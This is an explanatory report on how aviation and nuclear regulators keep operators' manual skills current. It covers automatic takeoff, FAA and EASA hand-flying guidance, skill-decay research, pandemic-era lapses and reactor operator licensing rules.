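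A count of a pilot's takeoffs is harder to interpret when the aircraft performs part of the takeoff itself. On November 30, 2026, Embraer announced that Brazil's aviation regulator had certified an automatic takeoff system for the E195-E2, a regional jet. *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (Charpentreau, 2026) describes this as a first for any airliner. The FAA had proposed its own criteria for the system on October 27, but the United States has not yet authorized it.

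Pilots engage the automatic takeoff system by pushing the thrust levers to the takeoff position. They keep the aircraft on the runway's centerline as it accelerates, with some automatic help from the rudder. The system then raises the nose at the right speed, a step called rotation, and controls pitch and bank in the first part of the climb. It also keeps the aircraft on its track after liftoff, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. The pilots watch the speed to check that rotation happens when it should.

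Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* that the FAA needed new criteria for the system because its existing ones assume manual flight. The existing criteria allow for differences in how pilots raise the nose, while the proposed ones allow for sensor errors and the system's tolerances. Under the proposed limits, which Ryan (2026) gives in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, the system could lengthen the takeoff by no more than 1 percent with both engines running. After an engine failure, the takeoff distance could not exceed the figure in the flight manual. These standards apply to the aircraft and do not change the recency rule for pilots.

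If the FAA approves the system, a pilot could make three automatic takeoffs in 90 days. In each one, the pilot would steer along the runway, watch the speed and be ready to stop. This is useful practice, and the decision to stop may be the most important part of a takeoff. But the three takeoffs would be no evidence that the pilot can raise the nose at the right rate or hold the climb by hand after an engine fails. It is also unclear whether the pilot "has made" these takeoffs in the sense of section 121.439, because the rule dates from 1978 and was not written with such a system in mind. If they count, and automatic landings count too, a pilot could stay current without any hand flying in the air.

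Requalifying after recency lapses might not expose the problem either. The pilot has to make a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, but the FAA's proposed criteria for the system also cover engine failures, so the system might raise the nose during that takeoff unless the check pilot switches it off.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, opposed the FAA's proposal in a letter on November 27. Ryan (2026), in *Pilots’ Union Opposes Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, quotes the union's objection that the system turns the pilot into "a monitor of an automated maneuver" at a moment that may call for quick, skilled action. The union wants pilots to be able to override the system immediately and to get both visible and audible warnings if it fails. It also complained that nobody had supplied data to show a safety benefit. The union has an interest in keeping pilots at the controls, but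 Bainbridge made much the same argument about process plants. An override is useful only if the pilot can still fly the takeoff by hand, and the current count would not show that.

Embraer argues that automatic rotation varies less than human technique, which would let airlines carry more from short runways. According to Warwick's *Embraer Develops Training Plan To Support Automatic Takeoff Capability*, the company expects pilot training to be simple because the system mimics a manual takeoff. That is plausible for pilots who already know how to take off by hand, but it is less clear how they would keep that ability after several years of automatic takeoffs, or how new pilots would get much practice.

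Regulators have not needed to count manual and automatic landings separately, because pilots still make most landings by hand. The rule does not require this, but the habit has made the landing count a rough measure of manual practice. Automatic takeoff could end the same habit for takeoffs, since an airline that buys the system to carry more passengers or fuel has a reason to use it routinely. Regulators could then require at least one of the three takeoffs to be manual, in the aircraft or a simulator, and airlines would have to record which ones were.

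## What have regulators said about flying by hand?

Since 2013, the FAA and EASA have both told airlines that pilots should practice flying by hand on ordinary flights, when conditions allow, as well as in the simulator. Neither agency requires this practice on ordinary flights or has said how much is enough. The FAA also advises airlines not to set a quota for hand flying unless scientific evidence supports it, and in 2016 one of the agency's advisory committees knew of no such evidence.

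### From encouragement to detailed advice

The guidance began in January 2013 with the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert to airlines. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA warned that constant use of autoflight could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low and the aircraft is outside the high-altitude airspace where they must use the autopilot. Airlines do not have to follow such alerts.

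Three months later, EASA issued *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), a bulletin that was also non-binding. Airline policies in Europe ranged from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. Without choosing between these policies, EASA asked each airline to identify suitable opportunities for practice, describe the conditions in its manual, and agree them with its national authority.

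The FAA's next alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), adopted most of the text of a recommendation from the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, a forum in which the US industry makes recommendations on pilot training. The committee's *Recommendation 16-9* (2016) called for pilots to practice hand flying beyond the first 1,000 feet of the departure and the last 1,000 feet of the approach. The alert says airlines should encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the whole flight. Pilots should also be able to practice with different combinations of equipment switched off: the autopilot, the automatic thrust, and the flight director, which displays guidance bars for the pilot to follow. The captain should decide case by case, after considering the weather, traffic, time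 of day, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night.

In 2022 the FAA expanded this advice in its circular on flightpath management, which it still lists as active. The circular is not legally binding either, and airlines may meet the training rules in other ways. It recommends that they plan how pilots regain manual skills after an absence, give long-haul relief pilots regular time at the controls, and formally assess the risks they find in their data. It also suggests an exercise that is harder than the usual ones and similar to a task that gave the Asiana 214 crew trouble. Pilots fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

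The United States presented a draft of the circular to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2022), which audits the FAA for the US Department of Transportation, surveyed foreign aviation authorities and found that their requirements on the use of automation varied. The FAA was then leading an international group to develop new standards.

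The main recent change came in Europe in June 2025, when EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) replaced the 2013 bulletin. EASA recommended the FAA's circular as guidance but noted that it suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight in normal operations. EASA wants a careful assessment of the conditions under which pilots may practice on commercial flights. It also decided that the problem did not justify a safety directive, which would have been binding.

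The two regulators differ mainly over how much to leave to the captain. Both want airlines to assess the risks, and both list similar conditions to consider. EASA wants the airline's manual to describe clearly when pilots may fly by hand, while the FAA warns against general rules and prefers the captain's judgment on the day. EASA's approach gives a nervous pilot clearer permission, but also makes it easier for a cautious airline to write conditions that its flights seldom meet.

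### Should airlines set a quota?

In a 2017 alert, the FAA told airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence." The phrase came from ACT ARC, whose working group explained that it knew of no evidence for a specific target and that the topic should be revisited if some appeared. The FAA left out this explanation, and in 2022 it made the condition slightly stricter by asking for "validated" evidence. The objection is therefore to setting a quota without evidence, and it would no longer apply if research supported a specific number.

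Ten hours a month is an unusually demanding example. A short-haul pilot at the controls on ten flights a month would have to fly by hand for an hour on each, which on many routes would include time at cruising altitude. A long-haul pilot at the controls on two flights a month would need five hours on each. A quota of one approach a month would be much easier to meet. Some pilots surveyed by IATA, the airlines' international trade association, for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) described a similar policy of flying at least one approach a month on "raw data," which means reading the basic instruments without the flight director's guidance.

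A quota is attractive because an airline can count it and a regulator can enforce it. If an airline "encourages" hand flying, an inspector has no obvious way to decide whether it encourages enough. With a quota, the inspector could check the airline's flight recordings against it. A quota would also help a copilot whose captain prefers the autopilot, because the copilot could point to a requirement. Regulators already accept this reasoning for landings, since the 90-day rule is a quota.

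No regulator has proposed a quota for hand flying in these documents. The closest to official support is a 2016 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*. The auditors criticized the FAA for having no way to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. They asked for standards to judge whether pilots get enough training opportunities to maintain their manual skills, but not for a minimum number of hours. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), by the training-industry publisher Halldale, reports that a survey of 22 or 23 airlines found divided opinions on whether some manual practice should be mandatory. Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey, doubted that making practice mandatory always leads to a better solution.

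A quota could push pilots to fly by hand at the wrong time. Suppose a pilot needs one more hand-flown approach by the end of the month, and the last flight arrives late at night, in heavy traffic, with a tired crew. The sensible choice is to leave the autopilot on, but the pilot would then miss the quota. The FAA does not give this as its reason, but the concern fits the agency's advice that the captain should be free to weigh the conditions. An airline could reduce the pressure by counting over a longer period or letting pilots make up the shortfall in a simulator, as they already can with landings.

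Like the landing count, a quota of hours might encourage the easiest practice, depending on how it defines manual flight. The FAA counts control of "pitch, bank, yaw and/or thrust" as manual flight, and its list of combinations to practice includes one with the autopilot on and only the automatic thrust off. A pilot could therefore fill part of the quota by adjusting engine thrust while the autopilot steered. A useful quota would have to specify which systems are off and which part of the flight the pilot flies by hand.

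The lack of evidence is a good reason to distrust any particular minimum, but it doesn't show that pilots get enough practice to be safe without one. A modest quota could still be worth trying as an experiment if the airline tested its pilots before and after.

### What limits practice on ordinary flights

Pilots cannot practice flying by hand in cruise at high altitude, where Air France 447 got into trouble. Air traffic control used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically, but the minimum is now 1,000 feet under reduced vertical separation. Airlines have to use the autopilot there to hold altitude accurately. In IATA's survey, only 168 of 3,778 pilots reported recent manual flying in cruise at high altitude. Pilots could practice in a simulator instead, but IATA also found that airlines seldom use simulators to train for cruise at high altitude and speed.

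Closer to the ground, more flights now follow precise satellite-based routes designed around automation. In a 2016 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General counted more than 1,550 such procedures in the United States, and seven of the ten busiest airports had significantly increased use of them for arrivals between 2010 and 2013. The FAA requires aircraft to carry suitable equipment for these routes but lets airlines decide how their pilots use it, so part of the limit on hand flying is the airlines' own choice.

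Hand flying also adds to the crew's work. The pilot at the controls has less attention for the radio and planning, and the other pilot has to set the instruments and monitor more closely. IATA asked pilots when they would avoid flying by hand, and in their written answers they mentioned bad weather 1,620 times, poor visibility 1,417 times, traffic 700 times and fatigue 567 times. These are sensible reasons, but they mean pilots get most of their practice in easy conditions, even though a sudden failure may happen in difficult ones.

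Company policy can remove many of the remaining opportunities to fly by hand. Of 5,241 pilots who answered IATA's question, 36 percent said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without any limitations. The share was 57 percent among pilots based in Europe and 13 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. Most of the others could fly by hand within limits, some of them severe. Pilots described a ban on manual flying above 10,000 feet, a requirement to keep automatic thrust on, and a ban on visual approaches unless there was no other option.

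Airlines also analyze recordings from their flights and flag those that went outside set limits, for example by approaching too fast. EASA recommends using this flight-data monitoring to find out whether more hand flying is making flight paths less precise. But some pilots in IATA's survey feared that a flagged flight would bring a warning letter or a call to the office, and one wrote that monitoring "is used to punish pilots." If an airline punishes small deviations, leaving the autopilot on is the safest choice for a pilot's career, even if the manual encourages hand flying. IATA recommended that airlines not use the data to punish pilots. Five years later, airlines in Advani's survey still reported the same fear.

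This complicates the case for a quota, because the airline would need the same recordings to enforce it. Pilots would have to trust the airline to count their hand-flown approaches without holding the rougher ones against them.

### Did airlines change what they do?

The 2016 audit is the best official attempt to find out what airlines were doing. Between March 2014 and November 2015, the DOT Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81, interviewed managers and pilots, and examined training documents. The FAA had issued its first alert a year before the audit began, but had not determined whether airlines had responded by giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

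Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Although this resembles the FAA's advice, the airline's managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. Only two of the nine airlines analyzed their data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

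Simulator training did not clearly make up the difference. None of the initial simulator programs the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots should fly manually, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator. A pilot who conducted evaluations on the FAA's behalf said most pilots turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded.

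Nine airlines are too few to give a reliable percentage. If two of nine discouraged hand flying, the share among all 81 could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to more than half. The sample also gave a small charter company the same weight as United Airlines. But the finding that the FAA did not know how much pilots flew by hand does not depend on the sample, because it concerns what the FAA knew.

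The FAA agreed with the recommendation on manual skills and replied that the new exercises in its 2013 training rule already dealt with it. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew that these exercises would be enough. The pilots' union, ALPA (2016), welcomed the audit's attention to the issue and stressed that airline pilots' skills are monitored throughout their careers. Inspector General Scovel (2019), in *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had since taken steps to emphasize manual flying, as the audit had recommended. But he still relied on the officials' earlier estimate of 90 percent and offered no new measurement of how much pilots flew by hand.

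IATA surveyed pilots directly, in a much larger survey with 5,650 respondents, and found little practice without automatic thrust. Of the 3,155 pilots who answered, 1,375 said they flew none of their approaches with both the autopilot and the automatic thrust off. Of 3,113 pilots, 1,650 said they flew none with the flight director off as well. When asked to rank the causes of declining manual skill, more pilots put airline policies first than any other factor.

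Some of IATA's figures are harder to interpret. Of 3,452 pilots surveyed, 37 percent said they had ever been reluctant to disengage the autopilot, which could include a pilot who left it on once in a storm. When asked about approaches, 614 pilots said they flew none with the autopilot off, while 526 said they flew all of them that way. Pilots make most landings by hand, so many respondents probably disagreed about how much of an approach had to be manual to count. Only 224 respondents were based in North America, so the survey is weak evidence of how American airlines responded to the FAA. A single survey also cannot show whether pilots practiced hand flying more or less after the guidance appeared.

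Advani's 2025 survey asked training managers and chief pilots instead. According to Halldale, 30 percent admitted that they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Every European airline claimed to know how proficient its pilots were, but Advani questioned some of those answers because the safety department sometimes monitored the pilots instead of the training department. The European airlines also all reported manual practice in simulators and on ordinary flights. That may be true, but they were describing their own programs, and one brief hand-flown approach a year could count as manual practice.

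Recordings of actual flights would be better evidence than either survey. Advani described an analysis at one airline outside Europe, which found that 25 to 30 percent of pilots began using significant rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Airline pilots normally need little rudder at that stage, so this suggests poor technique, even though the landings were not necessarily bad. The airline would not have found this by counting hand-flown approaches.

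## How fast do manual skills fade?

Experienced pilots who rarely fly by hand can usually still control the aircraft, though less precisely than pilots who do it often. They have more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position or working out which instrument is wrong. Researchers have measured both effects but have not found a number of days after which a pilot becomes unsafe.

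### Hand-eye skills and thinking skills

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was. Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave most of the work to automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014).

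Casner and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for U.S. airlines and averaged about 17,800 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director's guidance, and by hand on raw data. Only two said they ever practiced on raw data to keep their skills sharp. Even so, during the arrival they missed only 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots on raw data, compared with 4 of 48 on full automation. They made few errors on the approach. The climb after an abandoned landing was harder, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speeds. The researchers concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact.

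That conclusion needs some caution because a sample of 16 pilots is too small to rule out a moderate loss. The researchers also counted an altitude error only if it exceeded 300 feet, so a pilot could have become noticeably less precise without exceeding that limit.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All had learned to do this early in their careers, but none still practiced it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach by at least two nautical miles, six did not fly the published heading afterward, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

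The researchers also made all the airspeed readings false, much as ice did on Air France 447. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the copilot on Air France 447, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots then set off the warning repeatedly, one of them 13 times in total. They mostly knew how to move the controls when the warning sounded, but many could not work out what was causing it.

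About every two minutes during the ordinary flying, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped keeping track of the flight while the automation flew, and so lost the habit. That is plausible, but less capable pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse, and 16 people are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

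Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment did not measure a decline directly. A decline is the most likely explanation for the navigation results, because all 16 pilots remembered thorough training in navigation. It is a less certain explanation for the instrument failure results. Three pilots said they had never had much training in handling these failures, and those who practiced them in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one.

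### Recent practice and total experience

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline on a harder task. They flew a simulated approach on raw data, with one engine shut down and no automatic thrust. Cloud hid the runway, so they had to abandon the landing and climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner rated 22 percent of them as tolerable but weak. All 66 pilots had just passed their annual license check in the same simulator, which suggests that pilots who pass can differ considerably in manual skill.

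The pilots' total flying hours did not predict any aspect of their performance, but those who had flown more extended manual approaches in the previous month held their speed more steadily. They had flown between zero and ten of these approaches, with an average of three. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent approaches and variation in speed was -0.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19 percent of the remaining differences between pilots. This is a moderate relationship, but it matters because the crews of Colgan 3407 and Asiana 214 let their speed fall too low. Recent practice did not predict how closely pilots followed the radio beams to the runway. Ebbatson used about 70 measures of performance, so three or four might have looked significant by chance. Twelve did, although many of them overlap.

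The causation could also run the other way. Pilots often choose when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may choose to do so more often. Ebbatson's data cannot separate the effect of practice from that of confidence or talent.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) partly avoided this problem by comparing pilots whose jobs gave them different amounts of practice. They tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline on a ten-minute raw-data approach to Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud. Automatic thrust was available, but most pilots switched it off. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days, and the long-haul pilots two to four. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, even though long-haul copilots had about twice as many total hours as short-haul copilots. The type of flying predicted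 accuracy better than total hours or years since flight school.

These long-haul pilots were probably well within the recency rule. The copilots averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days. At that rate they would make about seven in 90 days, more than twice the legal minimum. If lack of practice explains why they flew less accurately, meeting the rule is not enough to keep a pilot as precise as a colleague who lands every other day.

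The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 on short routes and the larger A340 on long ones. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge in *Stirring the Pot* that this could have affected the results, but note that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike. They also found that pilots who mostly moved the sidestick along one axis at a time stayed closer to the path. Instructors could teach that technique, so more practice may not be the only way to improve accuracy.

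In a smaller study, *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate. This seems to contradict Casner and colleagues, who thought hand-eye skills were mostly intact. The findings may differ mainly because the studies used different standards. A pilot can fall below the precision expected in a licensing test and still be far from losing control.

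### What a gap costs on average

Researchers outside aviation have measured skill decay many times, usually by training people, testing them right away, and testing them again after a period without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles. It expressed each loss as an effect size, d, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ. If d is -1, the average person after the gap scores at about the 16th percentile of the newly trained group. The table gives the results by length of gap, with percentiles that assume scores follow a normal bell curve.

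| Time without practice | Number of results | Effect size (d) | Average person's place among the newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 | 50th percentile |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | -1.01 | 16th percentile |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | -1.52 | 6th percentile |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | -0.93 | 18th percentile |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | -0.65 | 26th percentile |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | -1.39 | 8th percentile |
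| 181 to 365 days | 11 | -1.03 | 15th percentile |
| More than 365 days | 3 | -1.27 | 10th percentile |

These figures do not form a forgetting curve, because each row combines different people doing different tasks. People don't lose most of a skill in two weeks and then recover some of it by the third month. Most of the tasks were done in laboratories, and only three results cover more than a year. The article also misinterprets its main finding, a loss of -1.4 after a year, as meaning that people performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level. The figure actually means that about 92 percent of newly trained people would do better than the average person after the gap. It does not measure how much of the skill that person has kept.

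The newest review, Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has far more data than earlier ones, with 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, and treats time as continuous. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use. At that rate, three months without practice would take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 41st, and a year to about the 17th. Performance on tasks scored on speed, or on a mixture of speed and accuracy, fell by 0.06 standard deviations a month. People lost half of their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy, 11 months for mixed measures and 13 months for speed.

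These estimates show much slower loss than those of Arthur and colleagues, who also included purely mental tasks. The half lost in six and a half months is half of what people gained in the training that researchers gave them. An airline captain with 15,000 hours has practiced far beyond that, so the figure does not show that a captain who stops flying would forget half of how to fly in the same time. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), by the same authors, says that definitive answers about how much skill people retain "remain elusive."

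Testing a skill also gives people practice at it, which makes forgetting hard to measure. If people get ten attempts and the researcher averages them, those who relearn quickly will seem to have forgotten little. Tatel and Ackerman recommend separating what people retained from what they relearned during the test. This is especially important in aviation, because a pilot whose autopilot disconnects near the ground has to fly correctly on the first attempt.

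### Why some skills last longer

Arthur and colleagues found a smaller average loss for physical tasks (-0.75) than for mental ones (-1.15). The average person fell to about the 23rd percentile on physical tasks and the 13th on mental ones. Casner explained the difference to Inside Science by comparing hand-eye skills to tying shoes, which people learn by repetition and then do without thinking. Mental skills require people to stop, think about the situation, and remember similar ones.

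Feedback may be another reason. A rusty pilot who pulls too hard sees the nose rise and can correct it within seconds, so the first minute of hand flying also refreshes the skill. A pilot who forgets to set the course for the final approach may not notice until the aircraft is miles off track. Earlier reviews found that people retain continuous tasks, such as steering, better than fixed sequences of steps. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but they suspected this was because most of the continuous tasks in their data were mental.

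Mental skills, however, are easier to practice than manual ones such as landing in a crosswind. A pilot can think through an airspeed failure in a hotel room, and Casner and colleagues suggest that simulators running on ordinary computers could maintain navigation and diagnosis skills. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the gap, so their figures apply to people who did not practice at all.

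How well a person first learned a skill also affects how fast it fades. Psychologists call practice beyond the first successful performance overlearning. A trainee who needs ten attempts to do a task without error and then does five more has done 50 percent overlearning. The extra repetition makes the action more automatic, so it takes less attention. Earlier reviews rated overlearning as one of the strongest influences on how long a skill lasts. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but only 30 of their 178 results reported the amount of overlearning, and the amounts did not vary much.

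Airline pilots have overlearned normal landings by repeating them thousands of times, but many have practiced recovering from a high-altitude stall only a few times, all in a simulator. Three months without practicing either should therefore weaken stall recovery much more. A copilot who has only just reached the standard for landings is also at more risk of losing that skill than a veteran. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-eye skills assumes thorough early training, and may no longer hold if airlines spend less time on basic flying.

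Very few studies of this kind have looked at licensed reactor operators. The general findings suggest that skill fade is a concern for them, because diagnosing a fault is mental work and serious faults are rare. But operators work from written procedures, so they do not have to recall every step, and they train often. Without studies that test operators after gaps of different lengths, it is hard to know how much these advantages offset the lack of real practice.

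### Pilots returning from the pandemic

In 2020 the pandemic grounded many pilots for months, and regulators in the United States and Europe temporarily relaxed some deadlines for recent experience, training and checks. This created a natural experiment larger than any researcher could have arranged, but most of the evidence from it is poor.

Olaganathan, a researcher at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, searched the reports that American pilots voluntarily file about safety problems. According to Fortune (2021), she found one that involved a lack of proficiency in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the following eight months. All of them concerned landings. One pilot who had approached the runway too high wrote, "I wasn't at the comfort level I would have liked." If such reports were equally likely in both periods, the chance of ten or more of the 11 falling in the second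 would be less than 1 percent. Airlines were also flying much less by then, so the number of these reports per flight rose even more than the total. But pilots decide what to report and how to explain it, and those who landed badly in 2020 may have been more likely than those in 2019 to mention being out of practice.

Suhartono and Kotoky describe a more serious case in *COVID-19 and air travel*. On September 15, 2020, an airliner with 318 people on board briefly veered off the runway after landing at Medan, Indonesia. The captain had flown for less than three hours in the previous 90 days, and the first officer had not flown since February 1, more than seven months earlier. Lack of practice is an obvious possible cause, but aircraft flown by crews who flew every week also ran off runways before the pandemic.

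Data on approaches cover many more flights. Spencer and Ovland, two lawyers who wrote about the pandemic for aviation insurers, report IATA figures showing that the share of unstable approaches had more than doubled. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it should be settled for landing. A change in what pilots chose to report probably doesn't explain so large an increase, but causes other than faded skills might. With little traffic, controllers may have offered pilots shorter routes, which left less time to descend and slow down. Aircraft were also often lighter because they carried fewer passengers, and many pilots were worried about their jobs.

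Many pilots retrained in a simulator before they returned, so the pandemic incidents probably understate how much skill they had lost. But both pilots in a cockpit were often out of practice together, which would have the opposite effect. Normally a pilot back from a long absence can fly with a colleague who is current. EASA's *Practical scenario SKILL DECAY Flight and Cabin Crew* (2021), which covers crews returning after more than six to 12 months, predicts that their abilities, from manual flying to decision making, will decline by different amounts. It would be useful to know how returning pilots performed on their first simulator attempt, before any retraining, and how this varied with the length of their absence.

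Even perfect data from the pandemic would not answer Bainbridge's question, because the grounded pilots had stopped flying altogether. A pilot who relies on the autopilot still talks to controllers, plans descents and watches the instruments every week. That pilot may keep many of the skills that grounded pilots lost and still be out of practice at hand flying.

### Do the intervals follow from the evidence?

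A well-founded interval would depend on how fast pilots lose the skill, how far above the minimum standard they start, and how many substandard pilots a regulator will tolerate. Suppose that the average pilot starts two standard deviations above the minimum and, without any practice, declines by 0.08 standard deviations a month, the average rate that Tatel and Ackerman found for accuracy. About 2 percent of pilots would be below the minimum at the start, 4 percent after three months, 15 percent after a year and nearly half after two years. A regulator that would accept 5 percent could set the interval at about four months, and one that would accept 10 percent could set it at nine. Real pilots may decline more slowly, but there would still be no threshold at 90 days, and the choice of interval would still depend on how much risk the regulator accepts.

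In the table from Arthur and colleagues, the loss is -0.65 for gaps of 29 to 90 days and -1.39 for gaps of 91 to 180. This difference does not establish a sudden drop in skill at 90 days, because the second figure comes from only seven results, on different tasks, and the table also shows a larger loss after one week than after two months.

Some of the rules fit the research. Casner and colleagues see the influence of the 1971 experiment in the general American rules. Under these rules, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Instrument flying requires more thinking, so a shorter limit makes sense. The experiment does not explain the airlines' 90-day rule, because it tested pilots after four months and did not compare gaps of different lengths. The studies by Ebbatson, Haslbeck and Casner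 cannot explain it either, because they came decades after the rule.

The 90-day figure therefore probably comes more from custom and convenience than from measurement. It is about a quarter of a year, which is easy to schedule, and it gives long-haul pilots a reasonable chance to fit in three landings. That doesn't make it a bad rule, since most pilots land much more often than it requires, and no study has shown that a pilot who lands after an 89-day gap is dangerous.

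The two-year interval for practicing flight without reliable airspeed is harder to defend. The task is largely diagnosis, and few pilots have overlearned it, so the skill probably fades faster than landing does. Airlines might also have to vary the failures pilots practice, not just shorten the interval, since the pilots in Casner's experiment who practiced strange instrument readings did no better than those who did not.

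The research does not settle the argument about quotas for hand flying either. ACT ARC cited Casner's study but still knew of no evidence for a specific target, which was a fair reading of the evidence. Ebbatson's results suggest that pilots who fly more manual approaches in a month control their speed more steadily, but they don't show whether two approaches are enough or whether six are better than four. An airline could find out by randomly assigning its pilots to fly one, three or six manual approaches a month for half a year, then testing them in a simulator without a warm-up.

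## What must reactor operators do to keep their licenses?

An American reactor operator must work five or seven shifts every quarter, pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two years, and continue training in between. Federal rules also list 27 tasks and failures for operators to practice handling, including failures of the automatic controls, although a plant may replace the list with its own training program. Much of this system goes back to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators were licensed and their training met the rules of the time.

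### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically, but one instrument reading made it seem that the system already held too much water, so the operators reduced the flow from the pumps. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the reactor's core melted.

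The President's Commission, led by John Kemeny, investigated the accident and agreed that it would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But the commission did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It called the operators' training "greatly deficient," though perhaps adequate for running a plant under normal conditions. According to Time's *Energy*, the commission found that the training had met Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) standards, but that those standards were "shallow." A year later, Loring Mills of the industry's new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told Time that companies had been training people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly."

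Recency rules would have done little to prevent this. The operators were on shift and familiar with the plant, but nobody had prepared them to recognize this kind of leak. Similarly, the copilots of Air France 447 met the landing rule but had never practiced flying by hand at high altitude.

In January 1983 Congress told the NRC to issue rules or guidance on operator training within 12 months. The statute, codified as *Nuclear Regulatory Commission training authorization* (1983), calls for simulator training for new applicants and in requalification, operating tests on simulators, and requirements on the NRC's role in requalification examinations. The NRC published its rewritten licensing rules, Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in March 1987.

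The rewrite required simulators and revised the examinations, but it left more of the training to the industry. NRC's *Answers to Questions at Public Meetings Regarding Implementation of Title 10*, which came out later that year, explains that the agency would stop specifying the content of training programs and the qualifications of instructors, and would instead rely on INPO to accredit each plant's program. The staff acknowledged that this might leave a gap, but considered INPO's criteria equivalent to the NRC's. The change was surprising after an investigation that had blamed the NRC's shallow standards. The argument for it is that a company can design training around its own plant and its operators' mistakes, which a federal list of topics can't do.

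### Staying active

To keep active status, an operator must "actively perform the functions" of the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter (eCFR, section 55.53). This comes to 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of the 520 hours a full-time employee works in a quarter at 40 hours a week. Operators of research reactors and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter.

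These are calendar quarters, unlike the pilots' 90 days, which an airline counts back from the date of each flight. An operator could meet the minimum in both quarters by working five 12-hour shifts from January 1 to 5 and five more from June 26 to 30, with 171 days in between. Requalification training would normally put the operator in a simulator during that time, but the shift rule alone does not guarantee it.

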